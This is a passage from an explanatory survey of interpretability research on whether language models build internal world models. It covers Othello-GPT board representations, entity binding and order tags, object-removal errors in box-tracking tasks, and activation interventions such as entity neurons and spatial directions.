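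It is reasonable to doubt that a collection like this is a world model. Someone who knows how discs flip can apply the rule along any line, but a neuron for A4, B4 and C4 doesn't apply to the row below. The network has to learn the same rule many times, and it will make mistakes wherever it has missed a case. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grows during a game and reaches 7.1% by move 58, even though its first choice is nearly always legal.

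But a network that works out the board using many special-case rules still has a representation of the board. Some rules in Othello-GPT update a shared record of the squares, and others use that record to find legal moves. This is why changing one disc in the record changes the predicted moves correctly, even on boards that cannot occur. If separate rules linked sequences of moves directly to legal replies, we would have no reason to expect this.

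*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) provides further evidence that the record of the board is separate from the rules that update it. Each network was trained on both ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour, and in another, trapped discs disappear. Patterns from probes trained on ordinary Othello could edit the network's record of the board in a variant almost as well as patterns from probes trained on that variant. The networks therefore record the board in much the same format under different update rules.

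Many local rules are also partly what one should expect from this kind of network. An ordinary Othello program uses a loop to check each empty square in eight directions. If it ran all those checks at once, it would look like hundreds of separate rules too.

To test whether a network has learned a general rule for flipping discs or a separate rule for each line, researchers could remove from the training data every game in which a move traps discs along, for example, the top edge. Only a network with the general rule should then flip discs there. The experiment with the missing opening doesn't test this, because the lines of discs in the missing games also occur in the remaining games.

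On the evidence so far, Othello-GPT has a world model in the sense that it keeps a record of the game's current state, which Andreas calls a map. It could keep this record without representing the rules of Othello in any general form.

### When the state is uncertain

The moves of an Othello game fully determine the board, but most text leaves something uncertain, such as who wrote it or what the writer means. An ideal predictor would give each possibility a probability and update it with every new word. Researchers call such a set of probabilities a belief state, although the term doesn't imply that the predictor has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

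For example, a machine might print letters in a repeating cycle of three steps. It always prints A at step 1, always prints B at step 2, and prints either letter with equal probability at step 3. A predictor that starts reading at a random point gives each step a probability of 1/3. If the first letter is A, the machine was at step 1 with probability 2/3 and at step 3 with probability 1/3, because step 1 is twice as likely to print an A. The machine has since moved on, so it is now at step 2 with probability 2/3 or back at step 1 with probability 1/3. If the next letter is B, only step 2 can have printed it, so the machine must now be at step 3.

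After AB, the next letter is equally likely to be A or B, just as it was at the beginning. But the letter after that is certain to be A, while at the beginning it was A only half the time. The two belief states differ even though they give the same prediction for the next letter. If a network's activations distinguish these states, the activations contain more than the network's prediction for the next letter.

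The three probabilities add up to 1, so we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one step. In this example, the predictor always reaches a corner within three letters. For other processes, the predictor never becomes certain of the hidden state, and the belief states can form a fractal-like pattern inside the triangle.

Shai and colleagues (2024) looked for this geometry in transformers trained on the output of such processes. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, the networks represent the belief state linearly in their activations. Cao and colleagues also cite a follow-up which found that attention builds up each point by adding a small correction from every earlier token. Because the mathematics of the process specifies the pattern in advance, researchers don't have to guess which categories to look for. However, they need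 to know the hidden process, and nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text.

In Chawla and colleagues' study, the uncertainty is more realistic because many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Suppose an opening comes from ordinary Othello with probability 0.75 and from the variant with probability 0.25, and the next player would have ten legal moves in the first and five in the second. With random play, a move legal only in ordinary Othello has probability 0.75/10 = 0.075, one legal only in the variant has probability 0.25/5 = 0.05, and one legal in both has probability 0.075 + 0.05 = 0.125. The networks' average scores were above 0.98, on a scale where 1 is the best possible prediction and 0 is random guessing. The researchers also found a signal in the middle layers that indicated which game was being played, and by changing it they could control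 which rules the network applied. But when the two games differed sharply, the network settled on one early instead of continuing to give weight to both.

The moves of a human chess game don't directly show how good the players are. A linear probe of Karvonen's larger network could tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. Adding a pattern for high skill to the activations raised the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that the network would otherwise predict the moves of poor players, because a random opening looks like poor play.

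### From small worlds to ordinary text

These experiments show that training a transformer only to predict the next token can produce an internal record of a hidden state, and that the network can use that record. This refutes LeCun's claim that models of this design lack world models in principle, at least in the weak sense of the term.

The Othello results don't establish how often models form similar internal records from ordinary text. The 20 million random Othello games contain about 1.2 billion moves, all on the same 64 squares, and nearly every prediction depends on the board. Stories about boxes make up a tiny part of a general model's training data, and few of them require a record of where things are. Yuan and Søgaard showed that models such as Llama-2 can learn Othello from millions of games, but their results don't show that such models build comparable records when they learn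 from books and web pages.

The experiments also provide little evidence about whether a model's internal states can refer to things outside the text. The rules and the list of moves determine everything there is to know about an Othello board, whereas sentences about Paris don't determine everything there is to know about the city.

Perhaps the most important difference is that these small worlds always have the same parts. Othello-GPT can keep a permanent pattern for "E6 is mine" because every game has an E6. But a story can introduce an apple, a second apple and a box that no earlier text has mentioned. A model can't have learned a separate pattern for every combination of item and place, so it needs some form of binding, which is a way to link each item to its place as the story introduces them.

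## Tracking objects through a text

Researchers looked for records of objects in language models before anyone knew how a model might link an object to its place. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied BART and T5. Some of their texts described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix the liquids. Others came from a text adventure game with keys, doors and chests. After they trained the models further on these texts, linear probes recovered the full contents of 75% of the beakers. In the game, the probes recovered every tested fact for 95% to 97% of the objects and pairs of objects.

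Li and colleagues also edited T5's activations. They used two texts that began with the same description, but one then described draining the first beaker and the other described draining the second. In the activations for the first text, they replaced the part for the second beaker with the matching part from the other text. Neither text described two empty beakers, yet 75% of the instructions that T5 then wrote made sense if both beakers were empty, compared with 38% before the replacement.

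### From beakers to boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed the beaker results. Each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so 62.7% of the beakers tested still had their original contents. Many others were empty, often because of an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", which gives the answer without the earlier sentences. Together these easy cases made up 87.6% of the data. The probe was right on 86.8% of them and on only 3.1% of the rest. The editing experiment has the same weakness because it also relies on drained beakers.

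The part of BART and T5 that Li and colleagues probed processes the whole text in both directions, so its activations at a beaker's first description can reflect instructions that come later. The models behind present-day chatbots, such as GPT and Llama, process text only from left to right, so later text can't change their activations at the words "The apple is in Box 1". If such a model keeps an up-to-date record of where the apple is, it has to store the new version at a later word.

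To test whether language models can track objects, Kim and Schuster wrote a program that generates texts. Each text describes seven boxes holding up to three objects each, followed by up to twelve operations that put an object into a box, take one out or move one. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 1 contains". Its answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. Because the program places objects at random and has no single operation for emptying a box, the model can't work out the answer from common knowledge or from one word alone.

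GPT-3 and Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the boxes' original contents. A GPT-3.5 model did better, and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations on the same box. Kim and Schuster also tried an instruction to move the contents of one box to another without naming those contents, so that picking the last box mentioned in the same sentence as the apple would no longer work. GPT-3.5 still did better than guessing, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of operations grew.

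The GPT-3.5 models were trained on a lot of code, while GPT-3 was trained mainly on ordinary text. Kim and Schuster speculate that code gives models practice at tracking objects, because a program only works if its author keeps track of what each variable holds. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) found a similar advantage for open-weight models trained on code.

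### Tags that pair an object with its place

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for the mechanism behind the answers these tests measured. They gave a 30-billion-parameter version of Llama short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. To answer, the model had to link Alice to France and Bob to Thailand in its activations.

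They proposed that the model adds a tag to each item. Names and countries with the same tag belong together. If f(a) is the pattern for a country a, and b(k) is the tag for the k-th pair, counting from 0, then the activations at the country are

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k).

This predicts a way to re-pair the items. By averaging over many texts, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags, b(1) − b(0). Adding it to the activations at "France" gives

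f(France) + b(0) + b(1) − b(0) = f(France) + b(1),

so France now carries Bob's tag. Subtracting the same difference at "Thailand" gives Thailand Alice's tag. After this edit, the model's accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the tags on the names had the same effect. When the researchers exchanged both, the two changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding random numbers did almost nothing.

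When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position information so that it processed the two names as if they had changed places, its answers hardly changed, so the tag isn't simply a word's position in the text. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that the tags encode order, meaning whether an item is the first, second or third of its kind. In one of their texts, the coffee is in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H, and four more boxes follow. In the activations of Llama-2-7B, they found a direction along which the boxes line up in order of mention. When they moved Box Z's activations one step along it, the model answered that Box Z contains the stone, and two steps gave the map. Three steps should have given the coat but still gave the map, while four, five and six steps gave the expected objects.

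In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how Llama-3-70B uses order tags to get from a question back to its answer. They used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model puts one copy of the order tag next to information it may need later, as an address. When a question arrives, it builds a matching copy as a pointer. Attention connects the pointer to the address and brings the stored information forward.

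In one experiment, Prakash and colleagues found the pointer in the model's activations before the model had used it. In the original story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. In a second story, the characters appear in the opposite order and the drinks are new, so the answer to the same question is the first drink, tea. They copied the activations at the last token before the answer from the second story into the original. When they did this beyond layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activations there already contained the drink itself. When they did it at layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories but is the first drink in the original. The activations at those layers therefore contained only the drink's place in the order.

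Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model stores addresses because it processes a story before it receives any questions about it. Leaving labelled information in place and retrieving it when a question comes takes less computation than working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which tested nine models on ten tasks, found that order tags are reliable for pairs near the beginning or end of a text but don't clearly separate neighbouring pairs in the middle of a long list. The models also use two more precise signals. One lets the model find an object through the word it is paired with, such as "Box 4", and the other points directly to the object. A model therefore usually links an apple to its box using a mixture of cues, whose weights depend on where the pair appears in the text.

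### No running record

In all these texts, the objects stay where they are. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, asked what happens when objects move. They adapted the boxes task and mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

If a model keeps a running record of the boxes, the full record should be available after it has read the last operation. The researchers trained probes on the activations at "the" in "Box 1 contains the", the last word before the answer. One set predicted which box, if any, each object was in. Another predicted only whether each object was in Box 1, the box in the question. Most of the 100 possible objects are absent from any given text, so the scores below count only objects that the text mentions.

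In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for the whole arrangement never reached an accuracy of 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the probes for the queried box came close to 0.9 (chance is 0.5). Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast. Even for the queried box, 0.9 overstates how well the probes did, because they found 63% of the objects in the box, and only 57% of the objects they placed there belonged there.

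The record might instead be spread over the text, with each operation updating the box it affects. For example, after "The peach is in Box 1" and "Put the watch into Box 1", the activations at the second "1" might encode both the peach and the watch. Tang and colleagues trained probes at these points too. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found 29% of the objects that were in the box at that point, and 13% of the objects they reported were really there. In Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. This is the less secure of their negative results, because they probed only the last layer, where a model has nearly finished preparing its next word. They could have missed a record in the middle layers.

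A model might also wait for the question and then apply the operations in order across its layers. If so, earlier contents of the box should be easiest to decode in earlier layers. But the old and new contents both became decodable at around the same depth, which suggests that the model collects the relevant sentences all at once.

The model processes an added object in much the same way as an object in the opening description. Activations at the box number first take up the object's order tag. When the question repeats the number, attention retrieves the tag from the earlier occurrence and passes it to the last word before the answer, where the model uses it to find the object and copy its name. "Put the watch into Box 1" therefore creates another pairing, which the model has to find separately, rather than extending an existing list of Box 1's contents. CodeLlama-13B often finds only one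 of the pairings. On texts with a single added object, it gave the complete answer only 19% of the time, and usually named only the object from the description or only the added one.

### A tag that removes an object everywhere

Removal is harder to study because a correct answer leaves something out. Tang and colleagues compared how strongly a model favoured an object's name with and without a sentence that removes the object. As expected, when the sentence concerned the box in the question, it made the model favour the name less relative to other objects. The effect also appeared, though it was smaller, when the sentence concerned a different box.

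They traced this to a signal they call a remove tag. The researchers could use probes to identify which object had left which box from the activations at the object's name in the removal sentence, and more accurately from those at the box number. Erasing this information at the box number didn't change the model's answers, but erasing it at the object's name made the removed object reappear in them. So the activations contain the fact that the pill left Box 0 specifically, but the model's answer depends on a cruder signal that the pill is gone.

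The boxes task could not have revealed this because it never uses the same kind of object twice, so crossing an object off everywhere gives the same answer as taking it out of one box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three situations where these give different answers. In the table, the failure rate is the share of texts in which the model wrongly left the object out. The repair rate is the share of those failures in which erasing the remove tag at the best single layer brought the object back.

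| Situation | Failure rate, 13B | Failure rate, 70B | Repair rate, 13B | Repair rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from one box, then puts it in another | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

Suppose Box 0 contains a pill and Box 3 contains a jar and a pill. The pill in Box 0 is then removed, and the reader has to say what Box 3 contains. A reader who keeps a separate record for each object deletes only the record for the pill in Box 0 and answers "the jar and the pill".

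An example with invented numbers shows how a remove tag can change the answer. Suppose an object gets 3 points for being paired with the queried box and loses 2 for a remove tag, and the model outputs every object with more than 2 points. If the question is about Box 3, the jar is paired with that box and scores 3. The pill is also paired with Box 3, but the word "pill" carries a remove tag from the sentence about Box 0, so it scores 3 − 2 = 1. The model answers "the jar". If the question is about Box 0, the pill again scores 1, but this time leaving it out is correct.

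Erasing the tag raises the pill to 3 points, which corrects the answer about Box 3 and confirms that the tag caused the mistake. But by the same arithmetic, the model would then also report a pill in Box 0. Erasing the tag doesn't give the model a way to remove one pill and keep the other.

The three situations are not equally good evidence. A person told to remove the hat from Box 0, when the hat is in Box 3, might well assume that the writer got the number wrong and take the hat out anyway, so the 84% failure rate may include some reasonable readings. Failures in the other two situations are harder to excuse this way. With the peach, the larger model almost never fails, so it must have some way to let the later sentence override the earlier one. Because it fails so rarely, its 50% repair rate is based on only a few texts.

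CodeLlama-13B is also a weak tracker. In the format used for most of the experiments, it gave the complete contents of a non-empty box at most 29% of the time, and the researchers often had to require only a correct first word when choosing texts. Llama-3.1-70B did much better: given two worked examples, it was right 91% of the time when one operation affected the box and 57% when seven did. Both models are well behind the best models of 2026, and the drop in failures from 13B to 70B gives some reason to expect fewer in larger models. Signs of the same global removal also appeared in other model families, including some models without special training on code.

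### Stories about tidying a room

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) seems to contradict this. Drożdż and Heilbron thought the boxes task was more like running a program than reading, and nobody had given models and people the same texts, so they generated short stories about someone tidying a room. In a typical story, Mia puts a pen in a box, notices a coin in a drawer, moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet in the box. Models and people then had to say where one of the objects ended up.

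The simplest stories had one object in one place, and the hardest that people read had three objects moving among three places. The 48 participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, either in their own words or by choosing between two continuations. The researchers left out results from people who scored below 50% on a task. Accuracy on open questions fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest, and accuracy on the choice task fell from 89% to 76%. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so the number of things to follow seems to have been the main difficulty.

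The researchers tested models by comparing the probabilities they gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation. In the Pythia family, accuracy rose from 53.5%, barely above chance, at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, matching human accuracy at 410 million. Small models, like people, did worse on more complex stories. In another family, OLMo 2, accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter model and 7 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) were nearly perfect at every level of complexity, including an extra one with four objects that the human participants didn't see.

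A model could get some answers right from associations in its training data, because letters often go in drawers. Drożdż and Heilbron therefore replaced the objects with invented words such as "kel" and "pothlard", or with things that cannot be put in a bag, such as a volcano or justice. The models assigned the stories with invented words probabilities at least 10¹⁷ times lower, yet accuracy stayed within three points of the original, so associations between particular objects and places cannot explain the results.

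A model could answer these stories correctly with a simpler rule, which is to choose the last place mentioned in the same sentence as the object. In the story about Mia, this rule correctly puts the coin in the basket and the wallet in the box. It fails when Anna tips out Box 3, but it gives the correct answer to all eleven published example stories with open questions, including the most complex. It works just as well when the story involves a kel or a volcano. The controls therefore show that the models follow what the text says about an object, but not that they represent the room.

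This also helps explain how both studies can be right. Drożdż and Heilbron ask where one object is, and the latest sentence about that object is enough to answer. Tang and colleagues ask what a box contains, which requires finding everything that was put in and excluding everything that was taken out. The stories never use one name for two things, never remove an object altogether, and never empty one container into another. A model that looks up the right sentence when asked a question will do very well on them, even if it didn't track the scene as it read.

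A model beats someone with a 15-second limit partly because the person has to rely on memory, while the model's attention can reach every word of the story as it answers. Kim and Schuster didn't expect people to hold the contents of seven boxes in memory, but reported that they themselves had no trouble with the task when they could reread the text.

### Keeping what the goal requires

A model might represent only part of a scene because its task requires no more. Li, Cao and Cheung tested this in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (2024) with a planning task. The text describes a row of containers, the objects in them and a desired arrangement. The model must produce that arrangement by moving left or right, picking objects up and putting them down.

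They distinguish several ways to simplify the full state s of such a world. Each is a function φ that treats some states as the same, and the difference lies in what φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) guarantees:

- In a general abstraction, every action earns the same reward in both states and leads to the same simplified states with the same probabilities. A model that keeps this much can predict what happens next.
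- In a value abstraction, Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a, where Q\* is the most reward the model can expect if it starts with a. This ranks the actions without saying what the world will look like afterwards.
- In a policy abstraction, the best next action is the same, and nothing else has to be.

If the best move is to step left whether the key is in the bucket or the basket, a policy abstraction can drop the key's location, but a general abstraction must keep it.

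Llama-2-13B reached the desired arrangement in 3% of the tasks without special training and in 88% after training on the task. After training, probes at the point where the model chooses its next action were roughly 40 to 70 points better at recovering goal-related facts, such as the direction of the next object to handle, but less than 5 points better at recovering the locations of all the objects.

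Probes could still read the locations almost perfectly from the activations at the objects' own names. This is less impressive than it sounds, since the text lists each container's contents right beside its name, but it fits the findings of Tang and colleagues that details stay at the words that introduced them and only some reach the position where the model makes its decision.

Li and colleagues use this to explain why board-state tracking in Othello looked much more successful than tracking in ordinary text. The legal moves in Othello nearly determine the board, so a network that predicts legal moves has to represent almost all of it. But a model can answer a question about Box 1 without working out what is in Box 5.

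### Writing the state down

In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the model had to answer immediately. As with Othello-GPT, its fixed number of layers limits how many changes it can work through in sequence. Writing out intermediate steps eases this limit, because each token it writes gives it another pass through the layers, in which it can use what it has already written.

In the pill example, a model could write after the removal, "Box 0 is empty. Box 3 contains the jar and the pill." It could then answer any later question about Box 3 from that line alone. The running record that the probes failed to find would now exist in the text, and the activations would have to carry only one change at a time. The part of the tag information attached to box numbers fades as a text gets longer, and Tang and colleagues suggest that short steps also help by leaving less distance for it to fade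 over. Writing doesn't remove the underlying flaw, though. If the tag made the model write "Box 3 contains the jar", every later step would start from that mistake.

Some systems make the written record a separate component. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes programs that reduce an agent's history to a few named fields and discard the rest. For an agent that searches a house for an object, the fields include its location, the places it has searched and what it is carrying. The researchers hid one group of fields at a time to test whether the agent depended on them. Its success rate fell significantly for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36.1 percentage points. The system as a whole therefore uses an inspectable model of its surroundings, but this is not evidence that the language model would keep such a record in its activations without the program.

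### An object or its mentions

Whether these mechanisms represent objects depends partly on what the tags attach to. Feng and Steinhardt's experiments show much more than word association. The same tag can attach to any name or country, and moving it changes the model's answers about who lives where, though the text stays the same. In this respect, a tag is much like a variable in Quine's criterion, which ties several descriptions to one item. A program that only lists which words have appeared together has no such tag to move.

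But an order tag marks a mention's place in a sequence. When an operation adds a watch to Box 1, the model makes a new pairing, leaves the old one unchanged, and combines the two only if a question requires it. In a file of discourse entities, new information about a box would go on that box's card. The pills show the difference most clearly. The model pairs each pill with its own box, which is enough to tell them apart, yet the removal applies to the word and so affects both. One would expect the same failure in the entityhood test where two boats share a name. On the evidence from CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, these models retrieve well-indexed mentions of objects and only partly maintain the objects themselves. The larger model's near-perfect score on the peach suggests that this is a matter of degree.

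Defenders of language models can reply that if representing objects required a complete and constantly updated scene, most readers would fail too. Drożdż and Heilbron cite research showing that readers often settle for a "good-enough" interpretation, and their own participants lost track of a third of the objects in the hardest stories when they had to answer in their own words. Li and colleagues cite evidence that people also simplify their picture of a situation when they plan.

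This is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete scene, but it doesn't excuse the mistake with the pills, because a partial scene leaves things out. Someone who wasn't paying attention might not know what is in Box 3, but it would be odd to conclude that Box 3 had lost its pill because somebody took one from Box 0. We don't know whether people under time pressure ever make this mistake. Tang and colleagues tested only models, and Drożdż and Heilbron compared how often people and models make mistakes, not what kinds of mistakes they make. An easy way to find out would be to give people the texts about the pills and the peach, with the same 15 seconds to answer.

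## Changing a model's representations to see whether it uses them

In Tang and colleagues' experiments with boxes, probes at two places in the text could detect that an object had been removed, but only interventions showed which place the model's answer depended on.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (2024), Millière and Buckner compare successful decoding to reading the ripples in a pond after someone throws in block letters that spell a word. Someone with the right instruments might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent it. They list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for an activation pattern to represent something. The pattern must carry information about the thing, it must influence the model's behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the model must be able to get the thing wrong.

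A probe tests only whether a pattern in the model's activations carries information, while an intervention changes the pattern to test whether it influences the model's output. An intervention can also deliberately make a representation wrong, as when researchers edited Othello-GPT's record of the board so that it no longer matched the game.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Researchers can remove a representation by setting some neurons to zero or by subtracting what a probe detects. If the model then does worse, its performance depended on what they removed. They can also add a pattern to the model's activations, and if the output changes to match, the pattern is enough to produce that change.

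A third method, activation patching, copies activations from a model's run on one text into its run on another, as Prakash and colleagues did with their stories about drinks. The inserted activations at least come from a real text, but the model may never have combined them with the other activations in the second run before.

All three methods can give misleading results. One neuron often helps represent several unrelated things, so an edit meant to change one of them also affects the others. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when researchers remove what it encodes about location. If removing an equally large random component lowers accuracy to 72%, only two of the twenty points lost are specific to location.

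An edit can also produce activations that never occur in normal use. If a neuron's value always lies between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 removes its information but also gives later layers a value they never received in training. The resulting errors may be weak evidence of what the neuron normally does.

Finally, an edit can produce the expected output in an unintended way, such as by making the word "4" more likely without changing the model's representation of the apple's location.

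### Capital cities and directions in space

In an early study of general-purpose models, *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick examined how models recall facts such as the capital of Poland. A key step was often adding a vector that turns the activations for a country into activations for its capital. The vector from a question about Poland could also produce "Beijing" when applied to China, so it can't just make the word "Warsaw" more likely. The models used this mechanism to recall facts from training, but not to retrieve an answer that was already in the prompt.

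Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a map-like representation of a scene. They gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and trained linear probes that recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly. If the model arranges objects in something like ordinary space, the direction for "above" should be the reverse of the direction for "below", and adding "above" to "left" should give the direction for "above and to the left".

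Both were roughly true, but only after the researchers reduced the activations to the three dimensions that best separated the relations. In the full activations of a late layer, "left" and "right" were within about 15 degrees of exact opposites, while "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees off. Unrelated directions would be 90 degrees off. The sums were about 67 degrees from the combined directions in the full activations and 6 degrees in the reduced space. So any tidy spatial layout accounts for only a small part of what the model computes about these sentences.

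To test whether the model uses the layout, Tehenan and colleagues added one of the six directions to the activations at the last token and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of 600 attempts. The rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it consists of several tokens, but this doesn't explain why "behind" had the lowest rate.

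The researchers edited the activations at the last token before the answer, and the answer was the name of the direction, so the edit may only have made that word more likely. A better test would use a text in which the cup is above the table and the book is beside the cup. Researchers could change the activations at "cup" to encode a position below the table, then ask whether the book is higher or lower than the table. To answer "lower", the model would have to work out a new position for the book, which the edit doesn't specify.

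### Neurons for particular people and places

Neuroscientists once took seriously the idea of a "grandmother cell", a single neuron that responds only to the sight or thought of one's grandmother. Most now think the brain represents such things by patterns across many neurons. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for similar neurons in language models. Besides attention, each layer of these models has a block of thousands of neurons. Each neuron detects a particular pattern in the activations and, when active, adds its own fixed list of numbers to them.

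Their main subject was Qwen2.5-7B, which has about half a million such neurons. They chose 200 popular entities, including people, cities, countries and films, and ran phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" through the model. At the last token of the name, they measured how many standard deviations each neuron was above its average on 399 general phrases. If z is this number, the neuron's score for an entity is

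S = (average of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

where the average and standard deviation cover the phrases about that entity. A neuron whose z averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. If its standard deviation were 5, it would score only 20. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate "entity cell". For 99% of the entities, it was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

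Yona and colleagues suppressed each candidate neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor that they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. At −3, the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama was three times its usual size, with the opposite sign. Recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, on a scale they set using names the model didn't know, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. They counted a neuron as trustworthy if suppressing it substantially reduced recall about its own entity without making the model break down. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed.

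They also tried activating neurons when the text did not name the entity. In the question "Who is the spouse of X?", they set the activations at "X" to an average over many entities, then set one neuron to its typical value for a particular entity, such as Obama, or to a multiple of that value. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. The model answered 63.3% of the questions correctly with the matching neuron, but only 1.8% with a neuron for a different entity. Using five neurons instead of one helped with only one more entity.

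The comparison with another entity's neuron is a good control, because a general disturbance wouldn't bring back the right facts about the right person. But both experiments may involve activations that the model would never produce. Reversing a neuron's sign changes it more than setting it to zero would. When activating neurons, the researchers tried values up to 200 times as far from the average as the entity's normal value and reported the strength that worked best for each entity. They acknowledge that choosing the strength this way may make the results look too good.

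Accepting any of the top five tokens as correct could also produce false positives. If the neuron raises the probability of every word associated with Obama, "Michelle" could enter the top five even if the model isn't answering a question about a spouse. Researchers could rule this out by checking that "Michelle" drops out of the top five when the question asks where X was born.

If these neurons correspond to entities and not just to names, different names for one entity should lead to the same neuron. Yona and colleagues tested this on three examples. Most variant spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, as did "FBI" and the agency's full name, and "Paris" in several scripts. This is good evidence that the model brings different forms of a name together early on.

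The neurons look less likely to pass the opposite test, which is to distinguish two things that share a name. In the published list, Troy has the same neuron as Helen of Troy, Madrid the same one as the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Japan the same one as the Empire of Japan. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of each name, so some of these neurons may respond to a name's final word rather than to an entity. The researchers didn't test whether the neuron for Paris responds differently when a text is about Paris, Texas.

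The effects were also much weaker outside the Qwen family. The last column of the table counts the entities whose facts became available again when the researchers activated up to five neurons.

| Model | Cells that passed the check, out of 200 | Entities recovered by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

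In the four other families, variants of a name led to exactly the same neuron in only 30% to 50% of attempts. By contrast, the version of Qwen2.5-7B further trained as a chatbot kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Single neurons therefore seem to give access to much of Qwen2.5's stored information about famous entities, but other models may spread this function over many neurons.

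### Structure that exists only in the prompt

Qwen2.5 learned its facts about Obama during training, which also gave it practice at using them. But a prompt can define relations that no training text contains, and a model might encode these without being able to use them. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, February 2026) provides evidence of this.

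Researchers assigned unrelated words to the cells of a grid and gave language models a random walk through it, written as a list of the words in the cells visited. The models never received the grid. As the walk got longer, the activations for words in neighbouring cells generally became more alike, although in some cases the pattern later faded. This happened in the four open-weight models tested, three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2.

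After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed a rule, such as a word and the word two cells below it, and the model had to complete a new pair. On a four-by-four grid, accuracy was only about 40%, both for this rule and for a rule that moved one cell. For the one-cell rule, choosing randomly among the words that had appeared next to the given word would be right 33% of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75%, so the main difficulty wasn't learning the rule from examples.

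In a simpler task, the models only had to continue the walk. They did this reliably when the walk was at the start of their own reply, but had trouble when it was in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few formatting tokens. Their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a given context if it can be decoded but does not causally affect the model's response. They conclude that the representations of the grid are largely inert. They infer this from models failing at tasks for which the grid would be useful, rather than from changing the grid representation and finding that the answers stay the same. They also tested versions of Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 that could write out their reasoning before answering. These models did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

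In September, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. They placed up to 32 worked examples before the question, each with its own random walk, its own pairs and a correct answer. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar with three examples, without success, but kept the same words in the same cells throughout. Matsutani and colleagues assigned fruit names to the cells differently in each example, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one to the next. Worked examples improved performance in all nine models they tested, and GPT-6.1 Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 examples.

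Worked examples changed where Qwen3-4B represented the grid in its activations. A probe trained on activations without worked examples did noticeably worse on activations with them. The improvement didn't come from a better representation of the grid, since a probe's score for telling neighbouring pairs of cells from other pairs was 0.78 without worked examples and 0.76 with 16, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

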